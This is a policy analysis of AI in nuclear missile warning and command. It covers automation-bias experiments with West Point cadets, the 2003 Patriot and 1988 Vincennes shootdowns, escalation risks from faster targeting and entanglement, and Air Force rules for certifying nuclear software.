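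People changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is uncertain, though, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the index of AI background, and the highest score was 0.86. Changing an answer isn't always a mistake either, so these estimates are a better measure of willingness to follow AI than of automation bias.

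Telling people that the AI had "undergone extensive testing" instead of "still undergoing testing" raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points. The rate was about three and a half percentage points higher in harder rounds.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains many US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could see enough of the aircraft in those rounds to work out the right answer.

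| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct and following it could not cause an error. The adjusted figures come from a statistical model that covers only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, counting only those rounds roughly doubles the percentages. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI, but these adjustments change the result little.

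The adjusted figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often people follow wrong advice. But they don't give the chance that a wrong output goes uncorrected, because they count only people who changed their answers and leave out anyone whose first answer was already wrong and matched the advice.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to trust. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, would have had correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice 89% of the time. More likely, the count includes cadets who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. If 75% of first answers were right, cadets would have disagreed with the correct advice in only about 65 of the 258 rounds. They would have accepted the advice in 29 of those rounds and rejected it in 36, or about 55%.

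The 55% is only an illustration because it depends on an assumed 75%. But it casts doubt on the paper's conclusions that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that cadets and civilians were about equally averse to AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own first answers.

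The evidence for a difference in automation bias is stronger. The 95% confidence intervals for the adjusted figures, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap. Its cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians' practice scores were barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five untimed rounds are a rough measure of skill.

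The civilians also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had seen chatbots give confident but wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the task needs no knowledge of AI. But the task does require people to decide whether to believe an AI, and more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

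Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested and trained. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible in a real command post, where such a description should indicate more reliable advice. In the experiment, though, advice with that description was no more likely to be right, so the result also shows that a reassuring description can make cadets follow advice more often without any improvement in accuracy.

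Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier surveys, such as those by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, asked soldiers and cadets about their attitudes to AI. Their answers may differ from what they do when they have ten seconds to decide. There appears to be no comparable public experiment with missile-warning crews. The West Point study could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

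### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, queried the aircraft's identification transponder, got no reply and fired.

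The crew had followed the rules, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The transponder had probably lost power without the Tornado's pilot and navigator knowing. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

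Accounts differ on whether the crew could have waited. The British inquiry put the time they had to decide at about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, so its figure is probably the better guide to the time available.

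After this accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before any launch. According to Hawley, the second shootdown happened under this arrangement. Radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries below him were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. There was no missile where the track had been, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. Misplaced trust contributed, but the immediate mistake was that the officer either didn't know or had forgotten how the system would respond to his order.

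Operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that this information never reached crew training. According to a briefing on the shootdowns quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft "atrophy".

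The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews also engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period. Patriot shot down only two of these flights, or about one in 20,000, but they made up 18% of its 11 engagements. The Board thought that the largely automatic system would suit a heavy missile attack, but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

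### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But the crew wrongly told their captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and, in the last half-minute before he decided to fire, that it was descending towards them.

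The military code that started the mistake came from a separate readout. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that an operator had left this readout aimed at the airport, which both airliners and fighters used, while the airliner flew away from it. The readout probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The investigators thought that once the crew had heard "F-14", one crew member unconsciously distorted later information to fit, and they called this "scenario fulfilment". Several men remembered seeing an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The airliner was at 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship, and passed through 7,800 feet only as it fell.

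Kahn and colleagues overstate what Aegis did when they cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that the system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. Aegis displayed the altitude, speed and code, and people had to interpret them. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewing the investigation, wrote that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Under stress, the crew misread accurate data and attached one aircraft's code to another, but they did not overrule a recommendation.

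The senior investigator concluded that the captain might not have fired on the airliner if he had relied only on data from the ship's main computer system. The chairman doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship, it was not answering warnings, and the crew were already fighting Iranian gunboats. Yet the captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying directly at his ship, but the evidence did allow a different conclusion.

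A rule to trust the machine might therefore have prevented the 1988 disaster but not the Tornado shootdown, in which the crew that fired did trust it. A rule to distrust the machine might have prevented only the Tornado shootdown.

### When a human check reduces errors

The chance that a machine makes an error and its human reviewer misses it is:

P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(reviewer wrong | machine wrong)

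If the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's, the last term is how often the reviewer would make the same mistake alone. If the reviewer relies on the machine's label, or on the same misleading evidence, the term rises towards 1 and the reviewer catches almost none of the machine's errors. The table shows an example in which software misjudges 100 of 10,000 radar tracks. The reviewers' error rates are invented.

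| Reviewer | Software errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Misses 10% of software errors | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Misses 80% of software errors | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Misses 10%, but also rejects 2% of correct outputs | 10 | 198 | 208 |

The sceptical reviewer in the last row catches as many software errors as the best one but doubles the total number of errors by rejecting correct outputs, which are much more common than wrong ones. That might still be worthwhile if a missed error could kill a friendly crew and a wrongly rejected output meant only a short delay, but it would not be if the rejected outputs were warnings of real missiles.

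The battery crew's check on the Tornado was not independent of the software's classification. They queried the aircraft's transponder and took its silence as a sign of an enemy, but the software had already used the missing reply to classify the track. Calling someone with a wider picture of the airspace could have added new evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

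More reviewers help only if they judge separately. A second officer who checked independently and also missed 10% of errors would cut the 10 remaining errors to one, but an officer who repeated the first one's view would catch none of them. On the Vincennes, three others supported the report that the airliner was descending, but it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

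### What carries over to a missile-warning crew

The West Point figures of 8% and 18% are not suitable for calculations about nuclear warning. The cadets worked alone, could not ask anyone for more information and faced no consequences if they were wrong. The advice was also wrong half the time, whereas operational software would be wrong much less often. If Lyell and Coiera's finding holds for warning crews, the software's higher accuracy would make the crews more prone to automation bias than the experiment suggests.

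High stakes could instead lead crews to trust the computer too little. Horowitz and Kahn note that earlier research found people more cautious about algorithms when a decision matters more. Stanislav Petrov was right to doubt his computer in 1983, but his scepticism would have been algorithm aversion if the missiles had been real. Crews who have dismissed thousands of false tracks, and have never seen a nuclear attack, might mistake a genuine warning for another fault. A few minutes of disbelief would do much less harm to a country that planned to ride out an attack than to one that relied on launching before the warheads arrived.

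Omission is the more likely danger with software that filters false tracks. If the software labels a faint missile as clutter, no alert appears and the operator has no particular reason to look. Neither experiment tested anything like this. Researchers could test it by giving crews a long stream of harmless tracks, having the software wrongly discard one real missile, and recording how many people find it.

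Warning crews have some advantages over the Patriot and Vincennes crews. They usually have minutes to assess a warning, and their procedures require them to speak to the sensor sites, which can give them evidence that is not on their own screens. But a crisis could weaken these advantages. The Vincennes crew knew of intelligence warnings about an attack that weekend, which probably made the F-14 report easier to believe. Officers who already expect a nuclear attack might likewise find ambiguous signs of one easier to believe.

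### Remedies

The cadets' results are consistent with more training as a remedy, but the Patriot record is less encouraging. After 2003 the Army taught crews about the shootdowns and showed them how to question the system's classifications. Yet in a 2006 test of upgraded software, Hawley and his colleagues saw frequent attacks on friendly aircraft in conditions like those of 2003. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He thought that courses were still too short and that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

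The content of the training matters too. An introductory course on AI might increase misplaced trust if people with a little knowledge of AI do defer to it most, as the nine-country study found. Patriot crews would have gained more from a list of the aircraft movements that had caused software errors in tests than from a general lesson on machine learning.

Showing people the raw data helps only if they can read it correctly under stress. The Vincennes operators' consoles showed the airliner's true altitude, but as a number that each operator had to look up and compare with earlier readings. The investigators recommended putting altitude on the large shared screen, and the chairman suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending". They also wanted the transponder readout to follow the selected aircraft automatically, which would have removed the cause of the first mistake. Long explanations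 from an AI system are less certain to help. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, and that designs work best when they prompt people to verify the output themselves.

One such design makes people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This keeps the human check independent and gives engineers a record of disagreements to study. Both aircraft experiments worked this way, and civilians still followed wrong advice about 18% of the time. No participants saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show how much worse they would otherwise have done. In missile warning, a radar officer could report what the radar shows before seeing the fused estimate, but a crew facing dozens of incoming missiles would not have time to do this for each one.

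Commanders can also add approval steps or take authority away from crews. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that crews should not defer blindly, but doubts that people can reliably supervise a fast, complex machine however the Army arranges their duties. The second shootdown supports his doubt, because it happened despite the extra step. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the restriction effectively stopped Patriot from defending against them, though luckily no more missiles came.

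Drills with planted errors address the lack of practice most directly. In a simulator, instructors could plant a software error every day for an operator who would normally meet one in 100 days. The Defense Science Board recommended Patriot exercises with "unbriefed surprises", and the Vincennes investigators proposed flying target drones the way airliners fly during live missile exercises. Crews would have to distinguish these drones from simulated attackers nearby.

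Operators who meet a planted error every day in such drills may come to expect errors and start rejecting correct warnings, so instructors should also include alarms that look implausible but turn out to be real. They should score both accepting false warnings and rejecting correct ones, and tell operators how often the real software errs. Drills for nuclear warning should run on separate equipment, since the 1979 false alarm began when exercise data got into the live system.

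## Fast escalation: how speed and shared systems could lead to nuclear use

Calling a radar site, reading the raw data and asking for a second opinion all take time. Many analysts fear that AI will leave nuclear commanders with less of it, even if no government ever lets a computer launch a missile. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI shortens the time between detecting a target and attacking it.
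2. A rival fears that it could lose its nuclear forces before it can respond.
3. The rival adopts quicker launch procedures.
4. Its officers then have less time to catch a false alarm.

If all four hold, a country could start a nuclear war in response to an attack that never happened. Experts who met in Washington in February 2026 discussed much of this argument, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). An attacker might use AI to find hidden weapons, which could push their owner to use them before losing them. One panellist defended "decision latency", the delay while officials consult each other and contact the other side, because it gives them a chance to step back.

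None of the premises follows automatically from the one before. A country that fears for its missiles could build submarines instead of preparing to launch faster, and a quick procedure could still include a good check.

### How many minutes a leader has

Concern that a president would have too little time to decide on using nuclear weapons is older than today's AI. In the defence act for 2019, Congress asked for a study of ways to extend that time. Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out the study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

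If officers need five minutes to detect and assess an attack, three to brief the president, and five to send the order and launch, these steps take 13 minutes in total. These figures are illustrative, not official.

| | 30-minute flight | 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, briefing and execution | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Left for the decision | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Left if AI saves two minutes of analysis | 19 minutes | 4 minutes |

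The same saving adds about an eighth to the president's decision time in the first case and doubles it in the second. The officers who want AI in warning systems are right that faster analysis by the defender leaves more time to decide, because the missile's flight time is fixed.

The president may not learn much in the extra two minutes, though. Deliberation would start at minute six instead of minute eight, but American radars can't detect a missile from Russia until about minute ten, and no software can make them detect it sooner. The president could ask questions during the extra time, but only satellite data would be available to answer them. Staff could also use the time for something other than deliberation, such as preparing another strike option.

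The launch procedure can matter more than the analysis. Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says the American launch process takes two minutes for silo-based missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones. Even without help from AI, the president would have 20 minutes or 5 to decide if execution took two minutes instead of five.

A quicker launch procedure gives a leader who already plans to launch on warning more time to think. Faster launch is more dangerous in a country that could not launch on warning before. If the country keeps its warheads in storage, it cannot fire them within 30 minutes, however convincing a false alarm looks. Once crews have put the warheads on the missiles, the country can start a war over a false alarm that would have been discovered within the hour.

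The deadline also applies only to weapons and people the attack could destroy. American submarines at sea could retaliate hours later, so a president who accepted the loss of the silos would not have to decide within 17 minutes, or within two, as long as he or a successor survived to give the order.

AI can shorten the work an attacker does before a launch, as Maven did when staff prepared the strikes on Iran, but it cannot make a missile fly faster. A nuclear state therefore has more reason to worry about how quickly an enemy could find its missiles than about how quickly the enemy's missiles would arrive.

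### Finding missiles that move

Mobile missile launchers survive by moving before an attacker who has found them can hit them. For example, if a launcher moves once an hour, and an attacker needs 75 minutes to find it in a satellite picture and plan a strike, plus 15 minutes for the missile to arrive, the launcher will always have left. If AI cuts the 75 minutes to five, the launcher will still be there two times in three, assuming the satellite takes its picture at a random moment in the hour.

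Shanahan, the retired general who warned about AI distorting leaders' understanding of a crisis, thinks widespread use of AI to track other states' nuclear forces would be "especially destabilizing". There is no public evidence that any country can follow all of a major rival's mobile launchers.

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* examines the best recent evidence about such hunts, which comes from Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves, but only tens in each later wave. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force. American pilots had much more trouble finding Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991.

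The article attributes the campaign's results to years of intelligence work, infiltration of Iran's military and drones smuggled into the country, so the campaign is poor evidence for what AI can do. About two-thirds of the launchers survived, by Israel's own count. A country trying to disarm a nuclear rival would need to leave far fewer intact.

The same article applies a model by the researcher Wu Riqiang to an American nuclear strike on China in the 2030s. Even with China's mobile forces on high alert, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Only two or three missiles in silos would survive, even if China had armed all of them. But the United States would have to hold back much of its arsenal to deter Russia, and its conventional cruise missiles could not reach the silo fields deep inside China. Thirty warheads could also destroy many American cities. CSIS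 concludes that it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit its advantage.

That conclusion may not reassure a Chinese leader, who has to plan for what the United States might be able to do. If China had 100 launchers and an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one independently, five would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be only 0.6%. At 99%, that chance would rise to 37%. China could not tell which figure was right, and a software update in a foreign headquarters might raise it from 95% to 99%. An attack would be reckless in both cases, since even at 99% the attacker would face a 63% chance of nuclear retaliation, but a Chinese leader could still reasonably fear one.

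Submarines reduce this pressure much less for China than for the United States, even though China has the most reason to fear a disarming strike. China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at a time, and its submarines are far noisier than American or Russian ones. In a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters, from which even their newest missile could not reach most of the United States.

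### Attacks before launch

An attack that disables a missile before launch does not have to fit within the missile's flight time. American officials call such attacks "left of launch" because they come before the launch on a timeline that runs left to right. The methods include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the public use of the term to a 2014 memo in which the heads of the Army and Navy called for cheaper ways to defend against missiles. A 2019 Pentagon review then counted attacks on an enemy's missile forces as part of missile defence, along with interceptors and protective measures. These documents show that the United States wants the option of attacking those forces, but not that it has used AI to choose the targets.

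The New Republic's evidence about AI mostly concerns Rhombus Power, a company that forecasts military events. The company has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions, and a trade publication reported that it tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The magazine infers that the software could support attacks on missiles before they are launched. This is possible, since stopping a launch requires knowing that it is coming, but a contract to track launches does not establish that an attack programme exists.

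The company's software made 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 25,000 of them (78%) were accurate. That rate is of little use in judging how well the software could predict a nuclear launch. A program that predicted "no nuclear attack today" every day would have been right every time so far, but it could never warn of an attack.

Even a correct forecast of when an enemy will be ready to launch could be dangerous. If American software predicted that North Korea would be ready in two hours, officials who wanted to strike first would have to do so within that time. Knowing this, North Korea would have a reason to launch sooner or to let officers in the field decide when to launch. If it found a fault in its missiles, it might also wonder whether they had been sabotaged, as the U.S. Air Force did when it lost contact with 50 of its missiles in 2010.

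In its 2018 nuclear review, the United States threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems (Acton 2018, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*). Russia and China probably view such attacks at least as seriously.

### China's move towards launch on warning

China is the best current test of whether a country that fears for its nuclear forces will adopt faster launch procedures. Its arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to an estimated 620 now, and it has built about 320 missile silos since 2020. Using Chinese-language sources, Zhang (2026) concludes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the main motive for this expansion was concern about whether China's forces could survive an American attack and get through American missile defences. China's Defence Ministry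 denies that the country is competing with other powers and describes its nuclear policy as stable, according to Mahmud (2026) in *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion*.

Chinese military writers call launch on warning "early warning counterstrike". *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) quotes a 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science that describes launching after China has "truly" established that enemy missiles are on their way but before they explode. The idea predates today's AI, but AI that tracks launchers could strengthen a motive that accurate missiles and missile defences had already created.

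According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China, as summarised by Erickson (2025), Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. China also launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession as practice in December 2024, according to Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

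The Pentagon also thinks China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles, "very likely" to support early warning counterstrike (Breaking Defense, 2025). But a missile in a silo may have no warhead. Kristensen (2026) estimates that China had only about 34 warheads on its missiles in January 2026 and kept most of the others in storage, though he stresses the uncertainty. If both estimates are right, most of the loaded silos could not launch a nuclear weapon on an ordinary day.

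This may explain why experts describe the same evidence differently. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that China has the sensors, alert forces and command structure for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture but does not appear to have adopted it. Cheng, writing a month later, thinks China is probably doing so. China could also adopt the posture only when it feels threatened, which Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, considered more likely than a permanent change. Its crews would then be fitting warheads during a crisis, and American satellites might see this.

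Public evidence about how China would check a warning is weaker. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) judges that China probably does not require confirmation by two kinds of sensor. China has both satellites and radars, but its researchers are trying to combine data from the two using machine learning, which could make it hard to tell whether they agree independently. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. More recently, a Rocket Force research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command procedures.

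Richter and Tom admit they can't be very confident. Engineers who write about sensors would not normally publish the rules for a nuclear launch, so the fact that their papers don't mention a two-sensor rule is weak evidence that there isn't one. Chinese officers have also discussed the danger openly. In 2021 an expert writing in the military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

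There would be little time for any check. Cheng cites an estimate by Hans Kristensen that a Chinese leader would have only "a couple of minutes" to deliberate, about the same as in the 15-minute case above. China would arguably keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first if it launched on a correct warning, because the enemy would already have launched, but it would unknowingly break that promise if the warning were false.

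### What is known about Russia

Russia has had the ability to launch on warning since Soviet times. Under its published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, it might use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. It might also use them if an attack on important state or military facilities would disrupt its nuclear response.

The doctrine allows a nuclear response in these cases but does not require one. It also does not specify how long a Russian president would have to decide or what software his warning officers use. There is much less recent public evidence on these questions than on China's new silos, partly because satellites can photograph construction but not a change in procedure. Any claim that AI has already made Russia quicker to launch would be a guess.

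### When a conventional attack blinds nuclear warning

Entanglement could also accidentally create fear of a disarming attack. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, uses the term for systems that serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and for nuclear systems that conventional weapons can destroy. He worries about "incidental attacks", in which one side hits a shared system to win the conventional war but also damages the other's nuclear command.

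In one of Acton's examples, Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American defences are shooting them down. Russia attacks the American early-warning system to weaken those defences. Washington loses its warning of nuclear attack and concludes that Russia attacked the system to prepare for a limited nuclear strike on the United States.

A misread warning is only one danger. The United States also relies on satellites to find mobile missiles and guide its defences, so if they were attacked, it might escalate while it could still limit the damage of a nuclear war. If the United States were the attacker, China or Russia might think it had begun destroying their nuclear forces. Acton thinks nuclear threats, or moving missiles out of their bases, would be more likely first responses than nuclear use. But the other side could easily misinterpret those too.

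China's warning system would be particularly easy to blind. It has three to five warning satellites, and losing even one could leave it without coverage from space, according to Defence24's *Launch on warning*. It also has at least seven large radars.

Suppose that, during a war over Taiwan, the United States disables a communications network that guides Chinese anti-aircraft missiles. The network also carries data from several warning radars to Beijing, so the radar screens there go blank. Chinese officers had put the chance of an imminent American nuclear strike at one in 1,000, and they are certain that the United States would blind the radars before such a strike. Their new estimate depends on how likely they think a purely conventional attack would be to blind them too.

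| Chance that a conventional attack would also blind the radars | Chance of a nuclear strike, given the blackout |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |

The officers have the same evidence in both rows. They have good reason to wait if they know that the network is shared and that American planners might not know this, but good reason to panic if they assume that nobody would hit a nuclear warning system by accident.

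AI could make such an accident more likely. A program that ranked parts of the network by their value to Chinese air defence might put this one first, and would not exclude it unless someone had recorded its nuclear role. American intelligence had the right information about the school in Minab too, but in a different system. A planner who spent a day studying the network might notice the radar connection, but one with 300 proposed targets to approve that morning probably would not. This is an inference from how targeting software works, and there is no public case of it happening.

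In *Unraveling Entanglement*, a RAND study for the Air Force command that runs American bombers and silo-based missiles, Snyder and Blanc (2023) consider the concern overstated. They point out that the United States never fully separated its nuclear and conventional command systems during the Cold War. Some sharing is unavoidable, because a radar generally cannot tell whether an incoming missile has a nuclear warhead. Even if a country fully separated its systems, its rivals could not verify this without constant, intrusive inspections.

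These points are good reasons to reject complete separation as a remedy, but weaker reasons to dismiss the danger. Snyder and Blanc acknowledge that conventional and cyber weapons now threaten nuclear command in ways they did not during the Cold War. They also say that having many backup systems may make an enemy feel freer to attack any one of them, since losing it matters less. A president surprised by a pattern of losses might then escalate too early, for fear of losing more.

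Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, go further and reject the "use it or lose it" reasoning altogether. They note that countries have often used weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war. A more recent case supports them: in 2025 Ukrainian drones hit about 40 Russian aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with, so Russia had no reason to fear losing the rest of its arsenal. It would have more to fear from the same attack by the United States.

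The two sides agree on much of what to do. Snyder and Blanc want commanders to learn how their systems would degrade under attack, so that the losses don't surprise them. Acton thinks the simplest step is to make officials aware that an attack on a shared system may have a conventional purpose. In the table above, that knowledge makes the difference between 50% and 1%. Acton also suggests banning tests of anti-satellite weapons at the high altitudes where warning satellites orbit. Such measures are more urgent because the Pentagon plans to link nuclear command with the services' other networks, as part of the strategy that became CJADC2.

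### False information in a crisis

A warning can also come from outside the sensor system. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's Defence Ministry then said the story was fictitious. Nobody moved any missiles, and writing the story did not require AI.

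AI now makes it cheap to forge a convincing recording of a leader ordering an attack. A forgery would be most dangerous if it matched a real event, such as launchers leaving their base for an exercise. It could also cause errors in intelligence summaries written by software. If 40 websites repeat one forged recording, a language model might produce a summary citing 40 sources that confirm it, unless it is designed to trace each report to its origin.

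A model could also report a threat that does not exist. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest tracing such an error through the system with an event tree, a diagram in which each branch gives the chance that a safeguard works or fails. If an automatic check misses one false report in ten, and officers who read the original data miss one in ten of those that remain, one in 100 gets past both. If a quicker procedure leaves the officers no time to read the data, one in ten gets through, so ten times as many false reports reach the people who recommend a response, even though the software is no less accurate than before.

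These figures assume independent checks, but a forgery good enough to deceive the automatic one may deceive the officers as well.

Forgeries can do harm even when nobody believes them, because they make real messages easier to doubt. After an accident, a leader might post a video online explaining that a missile had gone off course, and the other side might dismiss it as fake. The two governments would instead need a line of communication that both had authenticated before the crisis, and staff who would answer it within a few minutes.

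### Whether AI could calm a crisis

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who previously worked on strategic stability for the Joint Staff, is more optimistic. In a paper published with the Federation of American Scientists report, he proposes judging each use of AI in nuclear command by comparing its risks and benefits with those of the existing process. He considers maintenance and logistics safe uses, an AI adviser to the president riskier, and software that redesigns a nuclear attack already under way riskier still.

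Long considers early warning one of the safer uses of AI. AI could quickly compare sensor data with past launches and with intelligence on whether the other side's forces are ready to attack. He thinks the added risk of a false alarm is "likely modest" because the current system is already partly automated. Comparing AI with the current system is the right approach for an official deciding whether to replace old software, but Long gives no error rates. He also looks at only one country's warning system and doesn't consider how a rival might react to that country's other uses of AI.

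Richter and Tom cite several Chinese analysts who share his optimism and expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Rhombus officials told Politico that the company had helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by establishing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. The company has an interest in telling this story, but it makes sense that a government would have less reason to act first if it can see that its rival is not preparing to attack.

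Software that can confirm that 12 launchers are still in their garrison can also give their coordinates to a missile crew. It may reassure the country that owns it, but it makes the country that owns the launchers feel less safe. AI that only improves a country's own missile warning is easier to justify, because a rival loses nothing if that country makes fewer mistakes.

Participants at the Washington meeting worried that fast systems would leave institutions too little time for judgement and correction. Governments could respond by giving leaders more time to decide instead of changing the software. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that the United States replace its plans for launching under attack with a "decide-under-attack" posture, so that a president would not have to choose a response while the warning was still uncertain. If the attack were real, the United States might lose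 most of its 400 silo-based missiles, and defenders of the current posture argue that giving up the option to launch under attack would make a first strike more tempting. US submarines could still retaliate. China could not adopt this policy as easily until its own submarines were harder to find.

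## Testing and approval: what could show that a system is safe enough

There is no public data on how often AI would make a serious error in missile warning, so an official who wanted to install it would first have to decide what evidence to demand. The United States has a strict process for approving software that controls nuclear weapons, but that process relies on people being able to read the code.

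### How the Air Force certifies nuclear software

The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)* divides nuclear certification into design certification, which establishes that equipment, software and procedures are good enough for nuclear work, and operational certification, which establishes the same for people and units. The commander of the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center decides both.

Designers have to meet four safety standards. An accident must not cause a nuclear explosion, nobody may arm or launch a weapon without a valid order, no weapon may be armed or launched by mistake, and weapons must be secure. The Department of the Air Force (2023) also requires missile systems to stop any one operator from sending the command that authorises and launches a missile.

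The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) contains most of the public detail on software. The rules apply to programs that handle data used to target, arm, launch, monitor or disarm a nuclear weapon. For the most critical programs, a team from outside the developer's organisation checks the code and looks for deliberate sabotage. The team rebuilds the program from its source code and compares the result, bit by bit, with what the developer delivered. Its members cannot work for the developer on the same program for at least three years afterwards. The Air Force may install only the exact version that passed.

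Launch software must wait for two separate human actions before the final irreversible step, but one action must be enough to cancel. The Air Force tells designers to avoid any system that arms a weapon unless someone stops it, so a human "on the loop", who only supervises and can intervene, is not acceptable at that step.

These rules leave out much of the software that could mislead a president. Missile warning is not on the list, and warning systems such as SBIRS go through a certification whose details are classified. Aircraft mission-planning software is exempt because the operator who enters the target data supplies the human intent. An AI tool that proposed the wrong target might be exempt for the same reason if an officer typed its answer into a certified system, which would then act on the wrong target.

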